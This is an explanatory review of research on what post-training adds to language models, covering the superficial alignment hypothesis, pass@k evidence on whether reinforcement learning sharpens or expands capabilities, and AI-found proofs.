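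Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. In 43% of cases, they preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's, the best model of the time, or saw no significant difference. LIMA's answers also tended to beat those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers improved the results, but more examples of the same kind did not necessarily do so.

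Many of the test prompts asked for advice, explanations or stories. People judging such answers immediately notice clarity and tone, and a model can learn both from a thousand well-written examples. The test therefore favoured the hypothesis more than a set of hard problems would have.

### A prompt in place of training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses no fine-tuning. Its method, URIAL, starts every prompt with a description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total. The sample answers address the question in a friendly way, and most then list numbered points and end with a short summary. One declines to help torture a friend who stole some money, and offers better advice.

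GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion weights | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Without the description and examples, the largest of these base models scored only 3.33.

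Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2 models token by token. They took answers from a post-trained model and checked, at each position, which token the base model ranked highest after the same text. The tokens matched at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the post-trained model's token was among the base model's top three. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and rarely in the facts.

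This is good evidence that the facts in these answers came from pre-training. But the comparison makes the change in behaviour look smaller than it was, because at every position the base model could read what the post-trained model had already written. Even so, it would have chosen a different token at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer, and a single "sorry" near the beginning can turn an answer into a refusal. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and agentic tasks may still require training.

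### Measuring the information in bits

Neither experiment defines "knowledge" or "format", and it is hard to compare a thousand training examples with a prompt of a thousand tokens. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put both on one scale. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The task's complexity at a score of $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$ on average. If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$, the complexity is

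$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the weights. The hypothesis then becomes a claim about length: for many useful tasks that no short program could do well alone, a short program is enough once it has a pre-trained model to work with.

Prompts, training examples and extra weights all fit this definition, because a program can contain any of them. The model also helps to compress text, since a method called arithmetic coding can use it to store a text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that text. At the invented probability of three in a million used earlier, "The soup is cold" takes about 18 bits, compared with 128 bits when its 16 characters are stored at 8 bits each.

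A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each question. A fine-tuning program contains compressed examples. It unpacks them, trains the model on them, and then answers with the trained model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights fixed. An adapter program stores these extra weights, normally at 16 bits each. The Python script that runs everything counts towards the program's length, but standard software libraries don't.

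Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and to Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion, all taken from the end of the main pre-training stage. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% when given only the question. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph) raised the larger Olmo model's score to 72.2%. The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts. If this one is too, the Python script takes up all but about 650 of its bits. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

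Further gains required much longer programs. A program of 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as long, raised the larger Olmo model's score only to 78.4%. SmolLM3's score levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is the size of the model itself, three billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program contained a complete retrained model.

These lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The bound for SmolLM3 is probably very loose. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the training data at about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A program that contained this data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

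After post-training, SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, but afterwards it too gained little beyond 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach. However, the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K in post-training, which could explain part of the effect. A short program for a post-trained model also doesn't mean that post-training added little, because whatever it added is in the weights, which don't count towards the program's length.

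### The critics' evidence

The hypothesis seems to imply that performance should stop improving after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it often doesn't. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 or more examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

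$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

With $b = 5$, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. On mathematics and multi-step questions, 100 examples eliminated most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more examples.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings like those in the original study can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

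Post-training can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after the model's pre-training data ended. Fine-tuning on these events raised the base model's accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 65%. On questions that took one more step, such as naming the father of the singer with the year's most-streamed song, the fine-tuned model reached 37%. A model that had first trained on multi-step questions about older facts reached 55%. This rules out the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which all knowledge comes from pre-training, but Zhou and colleagues claimed only that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pre-training.

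Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of the Olmo models, is a more surprising critic. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he argues that post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains, but he still calls the hypothesis wrong because he disagrees that the change is one of style. He cites a mathematics dataset on which performance kept improving up to 14.3 million examples, and reinforcement learning, which raised performance well beyond that level with a few thousand problems.

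Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance inside the network. They trained only the last layer of a Llama-2 base model to imitate the post-trained version. This layer turns the model's final internal state into scores for the next token. The researchers counted whatever the retrained layer could reproduce as superficial, because the earlier layers, which relate words to one another, stayed the same.

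The new layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, an average of 78% of the improvement in truthfulness, and 58% of that in mathematics. In one problem about pastries, the altered model set out the steps neatly and calculated the three costs correctly, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The post-trained model got the correct total, 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning needs changes deeper in the network.

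### Does the new definition answer them?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and Lambert that the definition should include the target score. Going from 72% to 78% may take far more information than getting to 72%, so a short program can still reach a good score even if the curve keeps rising. They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the last layer produces neither short programs nor high scores, and that knowledge can be superficial even if no single layer can express it.

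The reply to Chen and colleagues is convincing. In the smaller Llama-2 model, the last layer has about 131 million weights, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so a change confined to that layer isn't necessarily small. A prompt contains far less information but can affect every layer. So if one method of adapting a model fails, that doesn't show that the task needs a lot of new information.

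The reply to Raghavendra and Lambert mostly changes the question. They asked whether post-training improves a model's abilities, and a program's length doesn't show whether it does. The new hypothesis also doesn't specify how short a program must be, how high it must score, or how many tasks count as "many", so almost no single result could refute it. The hypothesis is about tasks that are complex without a model, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no good way to estimate that complexity.

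Another problem is that the definition puts no limit on running time. A short program could contain the rules of chess and instructions to play against itself until it became strong. Most people would say that such a program had learned to play, not that it had known how all along. Length also doesn't measure the work of finding a program, which can be considerable even for a prompt of a few tokens.

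Even so, the definition has made part of the argument measurable. Half a kilobyte or so can't contain much mathematics, so when a program of that size, run with a pre-trained model, solves 72% of a set of problems, nearly all of the information required must come from the model. The critics' results don't contradict this, and few critics would deny it. But the measurement can't establish the other part of the original hypothesis, that the information post-training adds is only about format.

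### When post-training makes a judgement worse

A small amount of information can do more than change a model's style. One bit is enough to swap "yes" and "no" in every answer. In November 2026, Laubrock's *Represented but misread* reported that post-training can make a model's answers worse even when the model still represents the information it needs.

Laubrock tested how well six base models and their post-trained versions could distinguish text written by people from text written by AI. The models had 4 to 12 billion weights and came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. He took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the words for "AI" and "human". He also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that make the same distinction from a model's internal activations.

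Let $A$ be the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one. Laubrock reports a measure from psychology:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(A)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing gives $d' = 0$, and a value of 1 means that the scores put 76% of such pairs in the right order. A negative value means that they put most pairs in the wrong order.

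The probes did well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chat messages and 2.66 on the newspaper passages. The models' own answers were often close to chance or below it. With identical prompts, post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, and $d'$ fell by 0.34 on average. On the textbook summaries, for example, Gemma 3 12B's $d'$ fell from 1.64 to 0.68, which means the share of pairs it put in the right order fell from about 88% to about 68%.

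The average fall was similar over three wordings of the prompt, at 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three wordings. Many models also gave nearly every text the same one-word answer, so $d'$ mostly reflects small differences in probability that a user would never see.

To find where the change happened, Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus as they processed the same prompt. Halfway through the network, copying the states for the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference in judgement between the two versions, while copying the states for the text itself had no effect. By that depth, the versions represented the text in much the same way but used it differently to reach an answer.

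However, weights in the early layers also contributed to the change in both models, and in Apertus the early representation of the text had changed too. In some other models, including both Gemma versions, probes at the position where the answer forms also became less accurate after post-training, so those models had lost some of the information by the time they answered.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could separate true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. But the Apertus base model tended to rank false ones above true ones, with a $d'$ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning corrected this completely. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of Apertus and OLMo 2 and found thousands of true-or-false questions, but none about whether an AI had written a text.

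He then tested the effect of training data directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. Some copies of the model received correct labels and others received random ones.

| Test texts | $d'$ with correct labels | $d'$ with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper passages | 2.18 | −0.06 |
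| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Each label is a choice between two words, so all 1,994 carry at most 1,994 bits, or about 250 bytes. On the newspaper passages, they raised the share of pairs in the right order from about 48% to 94%. The same labels made the judgements of chat messages worse, because features that marked AI writing in the news tended to mark human writing in the chats. The experiment shows that a small training signal can determine how a model uses what it represents. It doesn't explain the decline in the released models, which the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce.

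These results come from fairly small models, and the cues were simple enough that a classifier based on word frequencies did about as well as the probes. Within those limits, the results support the claim that pre-training supplies most of what a model represents and that a little further training can redirect it. They count against the claim that post-training only selects a format, because the models answered in one word both before and after post-training, but how well they judged changed.

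## Can post-training make a model succeed where the base model could not?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns from its own attempts without being shown correct solutions, yet it often becomes much better at mathematics and programming. Some researchers explain this as sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find if it tried often enough. Others think training can also expand the range of problems the model can solve.

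A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so we can distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one only by limiting the number of attempts. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore define a model's "accessible support" as the set of outputs it can produce within a limited budget of attempts and training. They call post-training elicitation if it makes outputs within that set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set. Much of the dispute over whether post-training creates capabilities depends on how many attempts each study allowed.

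### More attempts for the base model

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), which measured pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, the researchers mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, along with Llama-3.1-8B. The problems ranged from grade-school exercises to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They also tested programming and diagram-based mathematics, using starting models that had already had some post-training.

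With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Even on AIME, where the trained models began with a lead of nearly 30 points, the base models eventually passed them.

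Nearly all the AIME problems that a trained model solved were ones that its base model also solved at least once. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Trained models give less varied answers, which might explain the loss. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature until a trained model's output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems.

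Distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, had a different effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions from its much stronger R1 model, and the resulting model clearly beat the base model at every number of attempts. The solutions came from R1, so the smaller model didn't have to find them by chance. Li and Liu argue that the source of the candidate solutions matters more than whether the method is supervised or uses rewards.

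### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Guessing can inflate pass@k even on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that reasons badly and effectively picks a number at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, but a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Real guesses are less random, and a model that narrows the answer down to a few plausible numbers will guess it in fewer attempts.

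The usual way of calculating pass@k gives such accidents full weight. Researchers draw $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.8%, its pass@64 is 50% and its pass@128 is 100%. Its pass@128 would be the same if all 128 attempts were sound solutions, even if the one success was a lucky guess.

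To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the grade-school set, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound solution. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions for five of the six problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Luck therefore explains few of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

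### The same comparison for agents

Base models have seen a great deal of mathematics and code, so it isn't surprising that they can occasionally solve such problems. They have seen far fewer records of a program searching a website or calling a series of tools. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether base models can also match post-trained ones on these tasks. It compares 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. The benchmarks also check the intermediate steps, so lucky final answers are less of a problem.

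Oh and colleagues helped the base models with a "harness", made up of a simple prompt and software that accepts tool calls in a looser format. On one benchmark, the harness raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49%. It made post-trained models perform worse, so the team ran those models with each benchmark's standard set-up.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B solved over 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56%.

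| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training turned many uncertain tasks into certain successes and many others into certain failures. A shopper who wants an agent to work the first time should therefore prefer the post-trained model, but the base model overtook it at about three attempts. The smallest Gemma base model had still not caught up after 128 attempts. Larger base models can lose more successes to post-training because they can already solve more of the tasks occasionally.

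To summarise the loss in one number, Oh and colleagues first measure how much a model gains from extra attempts, relative to its room for improvement:

$$S(K) = \frac{P_K - \frac{1}{K-1}\left(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{K-1}\right)}{1 - P_1}$$

Here $P_k$ is the model's pass@k. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's. Suppose a base model solves each task half the time, while its post-trained version always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. For $K = 2$, the base model has $S = (0.75 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5$ and the post-trained model has $S = 0$, so the tax is 0.5.

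At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. But a positive tax doesn't necessarily mean that the base model solves more tasks. If post-training took a model from solving every task 10% of the time to solving 90% of them every time, the tax at $K = 2$ would be 0.1, even though the post-trained model is far better with one or two attempts. The pass@k curves are therefore stronger evidence than the count of 36 about which model solves more tasks.

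The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The developers haven't fully disclosed their recipes, which may include supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and in the main tests the post-trained models ran without their extended reasoning mode. Oh and colleagues did find a loss when they trained agents with reinforcement learning alone. They reduced it by raising the sampling temperature on hard tasks and lowering it on easy ones during training, which improved results with both one attempt and many. So part of the loss seems to come from how developers run the training.

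### Evidence for expansion

Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training runs, and longer ones might have a different effect. In May 2025, Nvidia researchers reported using ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to train a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A KL penalty limited how fast the model changed, and the researchers occasionally replaced the reference model with a recent copy so that learning could continue. The trained model beat the starting model at many values of $k$, and it solved some kinds of puzzle on which the starting model had failed in every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the starting model had been weak, and shrank on some mathematics tests. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so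 this was not a comparison with a base model.

In chess, researchers can see exactly which moves training makes more likely. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights from scratch on records of human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

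On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. Shen and colleagues overstate how rare such moves were before training when they describe them as nearly absent. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts.

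Training also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles when the model already preferred them. The two effects help explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 barely changed in the larger models. Reinforcement learning did more than make each model uniformly more confident. Uniform sharpening would work like a lower sampling temperature and raise every move's probability to the same power $\alpha$, but Shen and colleagues found that this formula fitted only moderately well and that $\alpha$ varied a great deal between positions. Still, training rarely gave a high probability to a move that the model would not have found in many attempts before training.

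Using tools might change the result, because what a model finds in one search can determine what it should look for next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it first has to find out who the director is. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure PASS@(k,T), the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts, each with at most $T$ rounds of tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, to answer questions with a search tool. One copy learned by reinforcement learning on 200 questions, and another by imitating expert solutions to the same questions.

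On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the starting model solved 77 and a copy trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, when each had 64 attempts per question of up to five rounds each. The trained copy solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. With a single attempt, the trained copy solved 33.5%, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

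That conclusion rests on six changed questions, which split five to one. If each were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that the training didn't cover, the same copy gained three and lost three. The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is stronger. Nine of the linked questions were solvable only by the reinforcement learning copy and one only by the imitation copy, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning copy mostly kept the starting model's search strategies and made the useful ones more likely.

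*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports larger gains. Researchers there trained GLM 4.5 Air to search collections of documents. Three rounds of training on writing biomedical reports raised one version's average score from 66 to 85. Averaged over the test questions, this version's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in 16 attempts.

For another version of the model, the Databricks group removed from the training set every question that the starting model had got wrong in all 16 attempts. After training, the model solved 37.2% of the removed questions at least once in 16 attempts, and it still solved at least once every question that the starting model had always solved. Some of this improvement would have appeared without training. If the starting model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row,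 and a 56% chance of at least one success in a fresh set of 16 attempts.

The studies differ in how much evidence they require before treating a success as new.

| Study | What counted as absent before training | Chance that a solution with 1% probability would count as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A move with less than 5% probability | 100% |
| Zhai and colleagues | No success in 64 attempts | 53% |
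| *KARL* | No success in 16 attempts | 85% |

None of these tests can show that a solution was impossible before training. *KARL* gives good evidence that training expanded what the model could solve within 16 attempts, but Yue and colleagues often found that the curves crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts. A test with 1,000 attempts per question would show whether the advantage lasts. Even if it doesn't, the gain is useful, because 16 attempts is plenty for most users.

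### Sharpening without checking the answers

Mittal and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning needs to check that a model's answers are right, which might be unnecessary if training only sharpens the model. They ran the same reinforcement learning program with two different rewards. One rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and the other rewarded answers to which the original model gave a high probability, whether or not they were correct. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

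| Method | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% |
| Beam search, without retraining | 69.2% |
| Rewarding probable answers, stopped early | 63.5% |
| Rewarding probable answers, full training | 19.6% |
| Rewarding correct answers, full training | 66.9% |

Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, did slightly better here than training with the task reward. On these fairly easy problems, a probable answer is often correct. On harder competition problems, with a stronger model, beam search did worse than ordinary sampling, and training with the task reward did best. This training also raised pass@k at several values of $k$, unlike the training in Yue and colleagues' study.

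Rewarding probable answers failed in the long run because short answers are more probable. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a three-token reply with a probability of 5% per token is more than three times as likely as a 200-token solution with 95% per token. Training raised the reward as intended, but it did so by teaching the model to write ever shorter answers. When Mittal and colleagues calculated the reward over a fixed length, this collapse largely disappeared.

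This experiment shows that the reward contributes information that the model's own confidence doesn't contain, which is evidence against the idea that confidence alone is enough. But training could use that information just to select correct answers from among those the model already produces, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model can learn solutions it would never have sampled.

### The base model barrier

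Under some conditions, training on rewards alone takes impractically long to find solutions that the base model could not. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves this for a simplified language model. Every prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens, and the model chooses each token from $V$ options. The reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise. With 10 options and 20 tokens, a random guess has a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of being right.

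Suppose that the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$. The number of answers that training has to check to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the term $1/\alpha$ is only 100. If the base model does no better than guessing, it is $10^{20}$.

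The barrier appears when training has to lower the error over all prompts. Suppose the base model gives useful probability to the correct response on 80% of prompts and is no better than guessing on the other 20%. Training can bring the error down to about 20% fairly quickly. To reach 5%, it has to succeed on most of the prompts where the base model guesses, and in the worst case the number of checks needed grows exponentially with the length of the response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other training method can do much better using only these rewards. They also prove that changing the pre-training method doesn't remove the barrier in general, unless there are enough labelled examples to make the error low before reinforcement learning starts.

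Feedback on unfinished answers avoids this problem. If a checker can determine after each token whether the response is still correct, the model needs about $V$ tries at each of $N$ positions, or around 200 tries in the example instead of $10^{20}$. But such a checker has to detect whether a partial answer is leading to a correct one. A program that confirms only that each step of a proof is valid helps less, because a series of valid steps may never reach the desired conclusion.

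In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reward by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. The task is to find how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The sparse reward was for the final answer, 117. The dense reward gave partial credit for five intermediate results, judged by another language model. Before reinforcement learning, they also fine-tuned one copy of the model towards the correct answer and another away from it.

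| Starting model | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Partial credit helped the unaltered model a great deal. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, but the model already solved the problem in about one attempt in 26. When the starting success rate was actually close to zero, the model learned some of the intermediate steps but never reached the right answer. The experiment also used only one problem, so it shows how a model finds a particular solution and doesn't measure general ability.

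The theorem describes a worst case in which progress on some prompts need not help with others, but real problems often share methods. The *KARL* model trained only on questions that the starting model sometimes solved, and then solved some that the starting model had always failed. A model can therefore learn to solve a hard problem without ever sampling its solution in training, provided that it can learn what it needs from easier problems. The proof also assumes that there is a single correct response and that training changes only the model's last layer, whereas most real tasks have many acceptable answers and training normally changes the whole network.

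### Combining skills the model already has

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how often the base model produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out each step of a solution when told which step to do. If complete solutions already appear reasonably often, training makes them more common. If the model cannot carry out some of the necessary steps, it probably needs more examples before rewards can help.

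A model may be able to do every step of a problem but almost never put the steps together. Suppose a problem takes six steps, and at each one the model picks the right step only 5% of the time and carries it out correctly 95% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 87 million attempts, so reinforcement learning would almost never have a success to reward. If a few worked examples raise its chance of picking the right step to 50%, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

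In artificial tasks with three small language models, Qu found that some models could perform every step reliably but still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of training on combinations of steps, reinforcement learning improved them substantially. Qu also cites an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two operations, $f$ and $g$, but never showed them $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the operations, and the skill carried over to new settings.

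Whether such a combination counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. The knowledge of $f$ and $g$ came from earlier training, but a model that can't combine them is no use to someone who needs $f(g(x))$. Finite sampling also can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, as Qu points out. Testing the steps separately shows why complete solutions are missing and what kind of training might produce them.

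### How pre-training sets the gains

If reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do, better pre-training should make it more effective. Shen and colleagues measured this with their chess models, which let them vary the amount of both kinds of training at a manageable cost. On puzzles of medium difficulty, they found that the success rate $R$ after reinforcement learning followed

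$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss after pre-training, $C$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in $C$ adds the same amount $g$, which depends on the number of weights $N$ and the number of pre-training tokens $T$. Models with a lower pre-training loss almost always did better, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models trained on more games also improved faster.

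The formula applies only while the model still has plenty of room to improve. Within that range, Shen and colleagues could estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. Pre-training mattered most when the total was small, because reinforcement learning was wasted on a poor starting model. They found the same relationship when they trained a language model with a billion weights on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints from different points in pre-training.

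General language models have seen much less chess than these specialised models. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving during reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Fine-tuning them first on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 model made their explanations fuller but did not improve their results, and Llama became worse. The researchers suspect that the models lacked knowledge of chess rather than the ability to reason. A thousand traces may have been too few to supply that knowledge.

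In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Other families of models gained little or nothing. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the improvement must already have been in the model after pre-training.

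Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards can improve a model by reinforcing answers it already favors. The model samples its most probable answers more often, so they collect more of the rewards, and repeated training on a few prompts makes them even more probable. This helps if those answers are usually right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. When it trained with them on 10,000 varied conversations, its results barely changed on one mathematics test and fell on another.

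Random rewards harmed OLMo 3 in both cases. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, a fine-tuned version fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school problems, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions hardly changed. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three abilities collapsed. The two sets of prompts differed in size as well as variety, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of repetition and subject matter. Still, a higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. A run with random rewards is a useful comparison, particularly for Qwen models, which many of the studies in this dispute used.

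### Proofs that were in no training text

In late 2026, AI systems proved results that no mathematician had written down. An October post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describes an OpenAI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, from the same month, gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its central algorithm without human input.

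In December, another internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem by constructing a counterexample. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero space, into itself. The site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* gives an account of this result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

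These proofs show that a language model can do more than repeat solutions from its training data. That is consistent with the argument for sharpening, because a base model can also combine known ideas in ways that no text contains, and a very large number of attempts might include a new proof. To find out which stage of training made these results possible, someone would have to give the base version of the same model the same tools, proof checker and number of attempts. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the models behind both Anthropic results are internal.

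On long tasks, small improvements in reliability can matter as much as new ideas. Suppose a proof takes 300 steps and a base model gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes the proof about once in five million attempts. If post-training raises its reliability to 99.5% per step, it succeeds 22% of the time. Every step was already easy for the base model, so in that sense training has only sharpened the model. But it has also reduced the number of attempts needed to finish the proof from millions to usually fewer than ten.

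## What does post-training take away?

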